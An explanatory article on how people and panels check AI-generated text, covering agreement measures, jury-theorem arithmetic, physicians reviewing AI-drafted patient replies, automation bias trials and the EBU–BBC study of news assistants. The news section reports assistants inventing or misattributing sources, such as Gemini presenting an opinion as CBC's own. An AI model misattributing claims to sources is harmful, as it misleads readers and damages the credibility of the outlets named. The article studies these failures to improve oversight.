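# Human checking of AI-generated text by review panels and simulated deliberation

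## What it means to check a generated text

Human checking of AI-generated text means having people read what a language model has written and judge whether it is correct. A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of writing to produce new text on request. Clinics use these programs to draft replies to patients, readers ask them about the news, and some researchers let them write entire papers. Their output tends to read smoothly whether or not it is correct, so a quick look is rarely enough to judge it. A person who checks a generated text is a reviewer, and several reviewers who judge the same text, or the same kind of text, form a panel.

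A generated text can be "right" in several senses. A reply to a patient can be accurate but too cold to send, and a summary of a public consultation can contain no false sentences but leave out half the people who wrote in. What a check establishes therefore depends on the question the reviewer has to answer and on the reference answer, which is the standard for scoring the reviewer's judgement.

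### Five questions for a reviewer

The most obvious check is whether the claims are true. Organisers can compare reviewers' judgements with known facts, errors planted in the text, or the verdicts of experts who have looked the matter up. The organisers know where every planted error is, but these errors may be easier or harder to spot than those a model makes unprompted. Expert verdicts cover the model's own errors, but experts can be wrong.

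Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024) warn in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* that people tend to think text is more likely to be true when it is easy to read. They attribute this to the halo effect, in which an overall impression influences how people judge each separate quality. Reviewers are especially prone to it when they rate the accuracy of a whole answer on a scale of one to five. The paper's remedy is to split the text into single facts and have the reviewer check each one, but reviewers can't judge from a list of separate facts whether the whole text is coherent.

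A reviewer can instead check whether the sources support the claims. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) define a simple test for this. A statement s passes if an ordinary reader of a passage P would accept the sentence "According to P, s". Suppose the passage gives George Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release of his album *Wonderwall Music* as November 1968. The statement that he was 25 when the album came out passes, even though the passage doesn't mention his age.

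The test deliberately does not cover whether the source is reliable, so a false statement passes if the source contains the same mistake. Any statement that the cited passage does not support fails, even if it is true. Reviewers check the statement against a passage they can all read, but this still takes judgement. Another of Rashkin and colleagues' examples gives the running times of three films and the claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The reviewer has to add up the times, know that these three films are the trilogy, and assume that all the figures refer to the cinema versions. Reviewers can disagree about such steps, so organisers often decide by vote. In *Evaluating and Modeling Attribution for Cross-Lingual Question Answering* (2023), three raters first judged whether an answer was understandable and then whether the passage supported it, and two votes in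 favour were enough.

Whether a machine wrote the text is a separate question. It has the clearest reference answer, because whoever runs the test can keep a record of how the text was produced, though the answer is less clear once a person has edited a machine's draft. Knowing who or what wrote a text doesn't establish its quality, since people also write false and useless things.

In practice, many organisations need to know whether a text is good enough to use. The reference answer may then be an expert's decision to send, publish or accept the text, or a measured result such as the time a draft saved. The decision and the measured result can differ. Elangovan and colleagues imagine a model that drafts email replies, and point out that how much users like the drafts may not match how much time the drafts save. A satisfaction rating is therefore weak evidence of usefulness.

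Finally, a reviewer may have to judge whether a text represents a group fairly, as when a model writes one statement to sum up the opinions of several hundred residents. The natural reference answer is the members' own ratings of the statement or votes on it. People disagree about whether there is a correct answer beyond those responses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) notes that critics doubt whether moral and political questions have correct answers at all, and that the problem in politics is often an ambiguous question. A poll can measure whether most members would endorse the statement, but there may be no answer that everybody accepts on whether it is fair to the minority.

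Reference answers often come from reviewers themselves. For *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), two people rated samples separately, then settled their differences to produce the reference answers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) used the majority verdict of 100 people on each item. An "error" in these studies is a disagreement with other people's judgment, which is weaker evidence of a mistake than a disagreement with a known fact.

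### Four ways to arrange the checking

The simplest arrangement is to have one person review the text. This takes the least reading time but offers no protection against that person's blind spots or bad days.

The members of a panel can each read the text and reach a verdict without hearing the others. The organisers then combine the verdicts by a rule fixed in advance, such as majority vote.

A panel can also deliberate, meaning that its members exchange reasons before they give a final judgement. Members form and revise their opinions during discussion, and a voting rule then combines the revised opinions into one decision, a step called aggregation. Some groups seek consensus instead of voting.

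In a simulated panel, language models take the place of some or all of the people. The simplest form is a model jury, in which several models score the same text separately and the organisers combine the scores. In a predicted jury, a model forecasts how particular people would vote, and the organisers combine the forecasts into a choice. A persona agent is a language model instructed to answer as a described person would. A simulated deliberation is a discussion in which models stand in for people. Simulation is appealing largely because it saves people reading time. Unlike a human panel, however, it raises the question of whether the models reach the same verdicts as the people would have.

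### Scoring the reviewers

When a reviewer's task is to flag false statements, the detection rate is the share of errors that the reviewer flags. The false alarm rate is the share of correct passages that the reviewer flags. Neither rate means much alone, because a reviewer who flags every sentence has a detection rate of 100%, and one who flags nothing has a false alarm rate of zero.

Suppose a text contains 100 statements, of which 10 are false. A reviewer with a detection rate of 40% and a false alarm rate of 10% flags four of the false statements and nine of the 90 correct ones, so most of the flags are mistakes. This reviewer has classed 85 statements correctly, while someone who flagged nothing would have classed 90 correctly. When errors are rare, a reviewer can get a higher overall accuracy by flagging nothing, which is a good reason to report the detection rate and the false alarm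 rate separately.

Both rates require a reference answer. Where there is none, organisers often look at whether reviewers agree with one another. Raw agreement flatters them, because two people who pass nearly everything will match most of the time without reading a word. Agreement beyond chance corrects for this. The usual measure for two reviewers is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

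"Observed" is the share of texts on which the two reviewers gave the same verdict. "Chance" is the share on which they would have agreed if each had given each verdict at their usual rate, regardless of the text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calculates it by multiplying the two reviewers' rates for each verdict and adding the products.

Correcting for chance agreement can matter a lot. For example, two reviewers might each pass 90 of 100 texts, with both passing 85, both rejecting five, and the two splitting on the other ten. They agree on 90% of the texts, but chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 for passing plus 0.1 × 0.1 for rejecting, or 0.82. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or only 0.44. If each had passed half the texts and they had still agreed on 90%, chance agreement would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.80.

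*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives a rule of thumb that kappa values above 0.6 are acceptable and values above 0.8 are strong. The same raw agreement can look poor or good by this rule, because kappa also depends on how often reviewers give each verdict. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) describes this as the kappa paradox. When one verdict dominates, chance agreement is close to observed agreement, and small changes in either one change kappa a lot. If one of two reviewers passes everything, observed agreement equals chance agreement, and kappa is zero no matter how often the two agree. *Move Fast and Mend Things* reports kappa values of 0.000 for this reason.

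A common response is to publish raw agreement beside the chance-corrected figure, as *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) does. Elangovan and colleagues go further and question whether chance agreement matters at all for conscientious reviewers who are not guessing. Their view seems too generous when the purpose is to catch bad texts. In the example with a kappa of 0.44, both reviewers rejected only five of the 15 texts that at least one of them rejected, so the low kappa reflects real disagreement about the texts that matter most.

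Krippendorff's alpha serves the same purpose, and *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) recommends it when there are more than two reviewers, some ratings are missing, or verdicts fall on a graded scale. Alpha compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means systematic disagreement. Researchers conventionally treat values under 0.67 as unreliable, though Elangovan and colleagues point out that even careful people agree less on hard or subjective questions.

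No measure of agreement can show that reviewers are correct. If the same plausible sentence takes in both of them, they agree perfectly.

### What a vote adds

The case for using a panel goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, who published his jury theorem in 1785. The theorem applies when a group decides by majority between two options, one of them correct. It assumes that voters are independent, meaning that one person's being right makes nobody else more or less likely to be right, and competent, meaning that each has the same better-than-even chance of being right. If both conditions hold, the majority's chance of being right increases with the (odd) number of voters and approaches certainty.

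Even small panels benefit from majority voting. Suppose three independent reviewers are each right 70% of the time (the voting figures here are only illustrative). All three are right 34.3% of the time (0.7³), and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time (3 × 0.7² × 0.3), so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With five such reviewers, the majority is right 83.7% of the time.

If reviewers are each right less than half the time, the same arithmetic makes a majority vote less accurate than a single reviewer. Three reviewers who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 35.2% of the time. When competence is unequal, a majority vote can also be less accurate than the best reviewer. A panel with one reviewer who is right 90% of the time and two who are right 60% of the time is right 79.2% of the time. Asking the best reviewer alone would be more accurate, but only if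 the panel's organizers could identify that reviewer.

A secret ballot stops reviewers from influencing one another, but it does not make their errors independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists common causes that push votes the same way, including shared evidence, training and concepts, and distractions such as noise or heat. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* argues that shared evidence is normal in courtrooms and on many expert panels. Reviewers who all read the same generated text also share evidence.

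Suppose that the three reviewers with 70% accuracy share a single judgement half the time and judge independently the other half. The panel is then right 74.2% of the time, midway between 70% for one reviewer and 78.4% for three independent reviewers, so it loses half the gain from voting. Kohli, who studies panels of language models, expresses this kind of loss as a number of effective votes. For k voters whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number is k / (1 + (k − 1)φ). With a correlation of 0.5, three reviewers are equivalent to 1.5 independent votes, and a panel of any size is equivalent to no more than two.

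The texts themselves also limit how accurate a panel can be. Suppose five texts in six are straightforward, and reviewers judge these correctly 80% of the time. The sixth contains a false claim so plausible that only 20% of reviewers recognize it as false. Average individual accuracy is still 70%. A majority vote of three reviewers raises this to 76.4%, but no panel, however large, gets beyond 83.3%, because the majority of a large panel is almost always right about the straightforward texts and almost always wrong about the deceptive one. Adding reviewers with the same information does not help with the deceptive text, so someone has to consult information outside it.

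Deliberation affects both of Condorcet's conditions, the accuracy of each reviewer and their independence from one another. When reviewers share what they know, each may become more likely to be right, and one person who has checked a reference can correct the others. But discussion also makes their judgements more alike, so the vote then contains less independent information. Reviewers who already think alike gain little from talking because they have little to share.

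The clearest danger is a dominant influence. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) uses a standard model in which each voter copies an "opinion leader" with some probability π and otherwise follows their own judgement. If the leader is exactly as competent as the voters, the correlation between any two votes is π². Three reviewers with 70% accuracy who each copy the leader half the time are right 74.2% of the time, the same as if all three shared one judgement half the time. Enlarging this panel eventually makes it worse. When the leader is wrong, each reviewer has only a 35% chance of being right, so the majority of a very large panel follows the leader and is right 70% of the time, no more often than one person. To avoid this, reviewers with 70% accuracy must copy the leader less than about 29% of the time.

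Majority voting, which all of this assumes, is often the wrong rule for finding errors. Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues (2019) point out in *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems* that Condorcet's model gives each voter a single accuracy figure, whereas real judges can both miss things that are there and see things that are not. A reviewer with a 40% detection rate and a 10% false alarm rate is right about correct passages 90% of the time but right about errors only 40% of the time, so Condorcet's competence condition fails for errors. The illustrative figures below assume independent reviewers with these two rates.

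| Rule for flagging a passage | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer alone | 40% | 10% |
| Three reviewers, any flag counts | 78.4% | 27.1% |
| Three reviewers, majority vote | 35.2% | 2.8% |
| Ten reviewers, at least three flags | 83.3% | 7.0% |

Suppose three reviewers each miss 60% of errors, independently of one another. If any flag counts, the panel misses an error only when all three reviewers miss it, which happens 21.6% of the time (0.6³). But a single mistaken flag is then enough to mark a correct passage as wrong. Majority vote nearly eliminates these false alarms, but it catches fewer errors than one reviewer working alone. A five-person majority would catch fewer still, at 31.7% of errors.

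According to Marshall and colleagues, a large enough panel will catch more errors and raise fewer false alarms than a single reviewer if the share of members who must flag a passage is above the individual false alarm rate and below the individual detection rate, here between 10% and 40%. A majority rule falls outside that range. Requiring three flags out of ten falls inside it, and the ten-person panel does better than the single reviewer on both measures. Requiring one flag out of three is also within the range, but the panel is too small, and false alarms nearly triple. A panel of three usually has to choose which mistake it would rather make. For a message about a drug dose, letting any flag count is easier to defend, because a missed error could injure someone, while a false alarm leads to a second reading.

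## Doctors checking AI-drafted replies to patients

Clinics that use language models to answer patients usually rely on one reviewer, the clinician who would otherwise have written the reply. The patient sends a message through a portal, a secure website or app connected to the clinic's electronic health record. A model drafts a reply, often using part of the patient's record, and the draft appears in the clinician's inbox. The clinician can send it unchanged, edit it, or discard it and write a new one.

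Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025) report in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* that nearly 90% of health systems in the United States have patient portals. Message volume rose by 157% during the COVID-19 pandemic and has stayed high, and clinicians often deal with the messages outside working hours. More than 100 health systems use AI-generated drafts of replies, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. The clinician's job is to judge whether a draft is accurate and safe to send.

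### A simulation with four flawed drafts

In 2025 Biro and colleagues reported a simulation of this task in *npj Digital Medicine*. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, they recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area. The physicians received 18 patient messages, each with a drafted reply, and four of the drafts contained errors. They edited the drafts as they saw fit and "sent" them, and the researchers checked whether the errors remained.

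Two of the four drafts contained visible errors. One misspelled the name of a medicine, and the other gave out-of-date advice on COVID-19 vaccination. The remaining two left out something urgent. One did not address signs of a possible blood clot, and the other gave generic advice about stomach viruses when the message described a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

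epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal properly with the error in each of the four flawed drafts. Only five flagged the omission in the reply about the child. On average, a physician missed two-thirds of the flawed drafts. One physician corrected all four, and the other 19 each sent at least one reply containing an error.

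Between seven and nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent each flawed draft unchanged. At least 13 let the error through, so at least four per draft must have edited the text without correcting the error. An edit is therefore weak evidence that the clinician found the error.

In a survey after the task, 19 of the 20 physicians agreed that the drafts were helpful, 18 that they were trustworthy and 16 that they reduced mental workload. Fifteen thought the drafts were safe to use, although at least 14 of those 15 had sent a reply with an error during the task.

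The study is so small that one physician changes any of these figures by five percentage points. The physicians may also have been less careful than they are at work, because the simulation didn't involve their own patients. On the other hand, Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians' attention slipped because most of the drafts were fine, and serious errors may be even rarer in a real inbox. When Chen and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 answer 100 invented messages from cancer patients, about 7% of the drafts carried a risk of severe harm or death, according to Hu and colleagues' review. At that rate, a physician would read about 13 drafts without such a risk for every draft with one.

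A panel that stopped a message whenever any member flagged it would catch more of the errors, but a clinic that adopted drafts to save its physicians' time is unlikely to have several people read every message.

### Drafts in daily use

Clinicians at work use drafts much less than those survey answers suggest. Among the live pilots in Hu and colleagues' review, staff used 12% of drafts in one (English and colleagues, 2024) and a mean of 20% in another (Garcia and colleagues, 2024). Afshar and colleagues (2024) found that use rose from 17.5% to 35.8% in a follow-up that added nurses, but clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of generated replies, describes the need for edits as near-universal and time savings as inconsistent.

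*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) suggests why time savings are so hard to find. It uses the activity logs of 75 health professionals at a large New York health system, who used 19.4% of the drafts. A reply took a median of 331 seconds with a draft and 355 seconds from scratch, according to NYU's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. Because only about one draft in five saved those 24 seconds, spending an extra six seconds reading each rejected draft would cancel the saving. The software also drafted replies to messages that nobody answered, which made up 80% of the total.

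Hu and colleagues also describe a randomised comparison by Tai-Seale and colleagues (2024), which examined 10,679 replies. Physicians with access to drafts spent longer reading, took just as long to reply, and wrote longer messages. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that physicians may spend more time editing a generated reply than they would need to write one themselves. The researchers compared generated replies with real ones and analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care physicians.

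The clearest benefit of AI drafts in live use is that clinicians feel less burdened. Garcia and colleagues found no change in reading or writing time, but clinicians' scores for workload and exhaustion fell significantly. Some evidence suggests that drafts can also improve replies. In a simulation by Tailor and colleagues (2024), retina specialists rated answers experts wrote with a model's help above those from experts or models alone.

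Selection probably explains part of the difference between near-universal editing and physicians sending flawed drafts unedited. Clinicians at work can ignore drafts, and ignore most of them, so many bad drafts may be discarded before anyone edits them. Biro and colleagues asked their physicians to review and edit all 18 drafts.

Descriptions of clinicians' edits don't fit well with another possible explanation, that they fix the tone and leave the facts alone. Tai-Seale and colleagues give examples of physicians who kept a draft's pleasantries and changed its substance. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation* studies appointment notes rather than replies, and reports that clinicians often corrected apparent factual discrepancies and softened overconfident diagnoses. But a clinician who has just seen the patient can check such a note against memory, whereas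 the physicians who read the reply about the child had to notice that a sensible-looking answer left out the crucial point.

Clinicians do correct facts when they notice a problem, but edit counts can't show how often they miss one, because a missed error produces no edit. Measuring that requires someone to check the drafts independently. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) draws on suitable data from Stanford Health Care, 146,681 sets of patient message, draft and final reply. With all three texts, researchers can identify an error in the draft and see whether it remained in the reply. The adoption and editing rates in the live pilots don't rule out a detection rate as low as the one in the simulation.

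### Automation bias and anchoring

The usual explanation for misses like these is automation bias, which *Augmentation or erosion* defines as the tendency to accept automated recommendations while disregarding contradictory information. Researchers first described it in aviation. Anchoring is a related tendency to stay close to the first answer seen. A drafted reply can encourage both because the clinician may read a finished answer before working out their own.

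Chen and colleagues' cancer study may show a sign of anchoring. Six radiation oncologists answered the invented messages, and their replies were more consistent when they had a model's help. The drafts may have reminded them all of the same good points, or they may all have relied on the same text. Either way, physicians who start from the same draft lose some of the independence that makes a panel useful.

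The best recent trial of automation bias with language models studied diagnosis rather than replies to patients. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 physicians in Pakistan who took part between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models that included how to critically evaluate the models' output. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside conventional resources. For half the physicians, the researchers deliberately added errors to the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three other physicians, who didn't know which group an answer came from, scored the reasoning against a rubric.

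The group with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for the group with flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups looked at the recommendations, though they didn't have to.

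These averages include three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If all the harm came from the other three, the flawed recommendations lowered scores by about 28 points on each. The trial had no group working without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether bad advice is worse than none. It also can't distinguish automation bias from anchoring, or either from persuasion by a plausible argument.

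Experience seems to protect people only partly from wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers. The suggestions were only category scores. Fluent text might well have a stronger effect by making suggestions seem more authoritative, but none of the studies in that review tested this directly.

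*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, found no sign of the problem. It compared consultation notes by doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment of the patient with notes by doctors who had not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, which the researchers took as evidence that doctors were not simply adopting the chatbot's conclusions. This is reassuring about wholesale copying, but it is much weaker evidence that doctors were not copying errors. A doctor who copied a correct assessment would often write the same note as one who reached it unaided, and a few copied mistakes would be hard to see in a comparison of whole sets of notes.

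### Tested remedies

The physicians in Pakistan still showed automation bias after their training, although the trial had no untrained group and so could not measure how much the course helped. A follow-up, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a warning system on 72 physicians with similar training. They worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. To set their expectations, half the physicians were also shown ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. The same half saw a traffic light and numeric rating for each recommendation, averaged from the ratings of three language models from different families.

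Physicians with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be very small or about as large as the harm in the earlier trial. Because the physicians received both cues together, the result doesn't show which one helped. The traffic light is more obviously useful to a busy clinician because it shows which recommendation to read closely. It could also do harm if all three rating models missed the same error and rated it green.

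The format of the advice matters too. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports an experiment in which 101 radiologists each diagnosed 20 real cases. Some worked without a model, and the others saw a model's answer in one of three formats. Accuracy improved most when the model set out its reasoning step by step. Radiologists were more likely to follow incorrect advice when the model gave a list of possible diagnoses instead. Step-by-step reasoning may have worked better because it gives the reader particular steps to disagree with. A reply to a patient normally contains no such reasoning, so a clinic that wanted this benefit would have to show the clinician an explanation separately from the draft. Both experiments concerned diagnosis, and the effect on portal messages could be smaller.

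### Finding an error and stopping it

Biro and colleagues scored the replies that physicians sent, so a physician who noticed the misspelled medicine but forgot to correct it would have counted as missing it. This is fair, because the patient would have received the same message. A Florida court case from 2026 illustrates how a reviewer can claim to have found an error and still fail to stop it.

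In *JMOR Properties, LLC v. Artist Alley Townhomes, LLC* (2026), a lawyer asked Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal to review a lower court's order. In his petition, he claimed that the appeals court had repeatedly granted such reviews, and he cited a nonexistent case supposedly from that court. On 30 June the judges dismissed the petition and ordered him to explain why they should not punish him.

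The lawyer replied that AI software normally researches and writes his first draft, and that he then verifies every citation and revises the text. He said he had done so this time and removed the fake citations, but then opened the wrong version for final edits and filed the software's original draft. On 12 August the court referred him to the Florida Bar for possible discipline. The judges did not decide whether his account was true. They thought that filing the wrong draft did not excuse his failure to verify the citations in it.

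The lawyer promised to confirm in future that he was submitting the correct draft, which adds another manual check by the same person. In *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*, Hopkins proposes tying the reviewer's approval to a specific version of the document, so that any later change is visible.

But that would not have saved the petition. The lawyer also gave the court the version he said he had meant to file, and it omitted all the controlling law, under which the court had plainly lacked jurisdiction since at least 1979. Someone can check every citation in a draft and remove the false ones without learning which cases are missing. The physicians who read the reply about the sick child had the same difficulty.

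A reviewer can find such gaps only by consulting something other than the draft. Hopkins describes another case, *Arbuckle v Tanner*, in which one side filed AI-generated court transcripts that appeared to carry a real transcriber's signature. The opposing lawyers obtained an independent transcript, compared the two and found 39 discrepancies. They then contacted the transcriber, who had not certified the documents.

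## Journalists rating AI answers about the news

Journalists routinely check a story by opening its sources and comparing them with what it claims. In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to check AI assistants this way. These assistants are chatbots that can search the web and link to their sources. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 271 journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated about 3,000 answers in 14 languages. The answers came from ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity between 24 May and 10 June 2025.

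The EBU describes no second, independent rating of any answer, so each verdict started with one journalist rather than a panel vote. Having 271 journalists let the study cover many answers and languages, but it didn't make any single verdict more reliable.

### From question to rating

The organisers began with the news questions BBC audiences searched for most often. They added EBU data and kept the 30 questions for which the most broadcasters had published material an assistant could use. They did not consider difficulty or try to trick the assistants. The final list included "Who is the Pope?", "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" and "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?"

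Every broadcaster put the same 30 questions to all four assistants, translating them where necessary. The Finnish broadcaster Yle asked them in both Finnish and Swedish, so there were 23 sets of answers and a possible total of 2,760 answers. Journalists rated 2,709 of these, with the rest lost to refusals, technical failures and absences. They also rated 353 answers to local questions, which don't count towards the headline percentages.

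Staff used the free version of each assistant with its default settings and started a new conversation for each question. They began each question with a request such as "Use NPR sources where possible", to see how the assistants handled journalism from the staff's own organisation. Broadcasters that normally block assistants from their websites lifted the blocks for the test.

The organisers then removed the assistants' names. Journalists may still have recognised some of the assistants, because Copilot's answers tended to be short and Perplexity's often came with long lists of links.

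The rating form asked six main questions:

- Is the answer factually accurate?
- Do the sources it cites support its claims?
- Do direct quotes match the source?
- Is it clear what is fact and what is someone's opinion?
- Does the answer add opinions that a reader might attribute to the broadcaster?
- Is there enough context for a reader who is not an expert?

For each criterion, the journalist chose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know", and described any significant issue in writing. For accuracy, "significant issues" meant errors that could materially mislead the reader, and "some issues" meant minor errors that would not. Journalists judged each answer by the facts on the day the assistant gave it, so later developments didn't count against it.

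The context question lets a journalist mark down an answer whose figures are all correct. ChatGPT told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events in 2024. Both numbers were in the source, but the researchers had enough information to investigate only 29 of the 219 events, and climate change had intensified 25 of those 29. The answer made the proportion seem much smaller than the researchers had found.

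### An answer about the Los Angeles fires

On 3 June 2025, staff at the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked Gemini how the recent Los Angeles fires had started, and told it to use CBC News sources where possible. Gemini answered that nobody had identified the precise cause of every fire, but that climate change had made the fires much more likely and more severe. It attributed the climate claim to "CBC News reports" and introduced a list of causes with the words "according to CBC News".

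The link beside the first of these claims led to the American broadcaster NPR. The answer cited five sources in all, including *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and PBS, another American broadcaster, but none from CBC. CBC's journalists found nothing like the statements in their own coverage outside interviews with experts, so the answer had presented an opinion about the fires as CBC's own.

The EBU treats this kind of attribution as a significant issue because readers can't verify the claim and may hold the broadcaster responsible for it. All four of its published objections to the answer concern attribution, not the account of the fires. An answer can therefore count towards the study's total even if it says nothing false about the news.

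Other significant issues could harm readers more directly. Perplexity told Czech Radio that Czech law prohibits surrogacy, but the law neither prohibits nor permits it. Someone planning a family could make a serious decision based on that answer.

### Making the ratings consistent

Before the rating began, a central team sent out written and video briefings, with examples of the difference between "some" and "significant" for each question. Afterwards, staff at each broadcaster reviewed every issue rated significant to check that the journalist had clear evidence and had classified it correctly. They compared similar cases and consulted the journalist if necessary. The central team then reviewed the data as well.

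This review was much better suited to removing false alarms than to finding missed errors. The EBU describes no comparable review of the answers that journalists had rated accurate. If the journalists caught only two-thirds of the major inaccuracies, and the review removed every false alarm, a reported rate of 20% would mean a true rate of 30%. Nobody planted errors in the answers, so the study can't measure what share of errors the journalists caught.

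The EBU gives no figure for agreement between raters beyond chance. It could have reported one by having a sample of 300 answers rated twice, which would have added only a tenth to the work. Journalists told the organisers that a single answer could take several hours to check. Even at one hour each, rating all 3,062 answers a second time would have taken one person nearly two years of full-time work.

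### What the journalists found

The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, and 20% had a significant issue with the accuracy of facts or quotes. The table lists facts and quotes separately. Where the EBU does not state a percentage, it is calculated from the EBU's published counts.

| Answers with a significant issue, May–June 2025 | Any | Sourcing | Factual accuracy | Quotes (answers containing them) | Context |
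|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 11% | 10% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 4% | 23% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 20% | 13% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 11% | 10% |
| All four | 45% | 31% | 17% | 12% | 14% |

Gemini had by far the highest share of answers with a significant issue, 76%, but the fewest significant errors of fact. Its high total came almost entirely from problems with sourcing. The organisers counted an answer with no direct link to a source as having a significant issue, and 42% of Gemini's answers had no such link. Journalists found false or uncheckable claims about sources in 54% of Gemini's answers, compared with no more than 4% for any other assistant.

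The EBU suggests that asking for a particular broadcaster's sources may have prompted some of these claims. Most people presumably don't ask for this, so Gemini's figure may be less typical of everyday use than the others. Without Gemini, the share of answers with a significant issue falls from 45% to about 34%.

Results also varied by subject. Excluding sourcing problems, journalists found significant issues in 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake but only 9% of those about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A different set of 30 questions could have produced a very different overall rate.

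The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) sorts the faults into 38 types, 14 of which concern sourcing. One type is faulty reasoning. For example, Perplexity found nothing on the website of the Georgian broadcaster GPB about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to the site, he had not. These narrower types could help reviewers agree on what is wrong with an answer, though they would still have to judge how serious each fault is.

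### How far the 45% can be trusted

The total depends heavily on how reviewers separate "some" issues from "significant" ones. Counting minor issues as well raises it from 45% to 81%. On factual accuracy, the journalists rated half of the answers completely accurate, 31% as having minor errors and 17% as having significant ones. A slightly stricter or more lenient reviewer could therefore have changed many verdicts. In one case, ChatGPT said that a French politician lacked "experience" where the source had suggested he lacked "preparation". The Spanish broadcaster RTVE called this a very relevant nuance, but another journalist might have accepted it.

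An answer counts toward the total if a journalist marks a significant issue on any one of the six questions, so false alarms accumulate as they do on a panel where any flag counts. If each question had an independent false alarm rate of 3%, about 17% of sound answers would be flagged at least once before the later review.

Differences between broadcasters suggest that reviewers did not all apply the same standard. The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another. Each broadcaster's set contained about 120 answers, so if the true rate were 45% everywhere, nearly all the shares would fall between about 36% and 54%. The assistants may have performed worse in some languages, but the EBU accepts that differences in how journalists interpreted the scale probably contributed. If the four broadcasters that worked in English had all rated the same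 50 answers, the EBU could have distinguished strict reviewing from poor answers.

The comparison between assistants is more reliable than the total because every broadcaster rated all four, so a strict newsroom would have marked all of them down.

Broadcasters also have an interest in the result, because assistants use their journalism and may keep readers away from their websites. CBC/Radio-Canada is among the Canadian media organisations suing OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over copyright. The EBU used the study to call for action from AI developers and regulators. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the October 2025 figures alongside the EBU's demand for enforceable accountability.

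Hiding the assistants' names protects against favouritism between companies, but the journalists knew every answer came from an AI assistant. They did not rate any answers written by people, so the study can't show how ordinary news reports would score on the same form. Still, the EBU published its counts and many worked examples, and whether a quote is invented doesn't depend on who checks it. Elliott's *Representation of BBC News content in AI Assistants* (2025), the BBC's report on its earlier study, suggested that a regulator or research institute might be best placed to run regular evaluations, to provide an independent view.

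The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds* reports that Reuters asked the companies for comment. A technical rebuttal from them would be useful, especially on whether asking for particular sources distorted Gemini's result.

### The BBC's first round

The BBC ran the earlier study in December 2024 and published it in February 2025. It covered the same four assistants, and the reviewers were BBC journalists with expertise in the subjects of the questions (Owen, 2025). They found significant issues in 51% of the answers. Tobitt (2025) reports in *Most generative AI responses based on news content contain inaccuracies* that about nine in ten had at least some issue.

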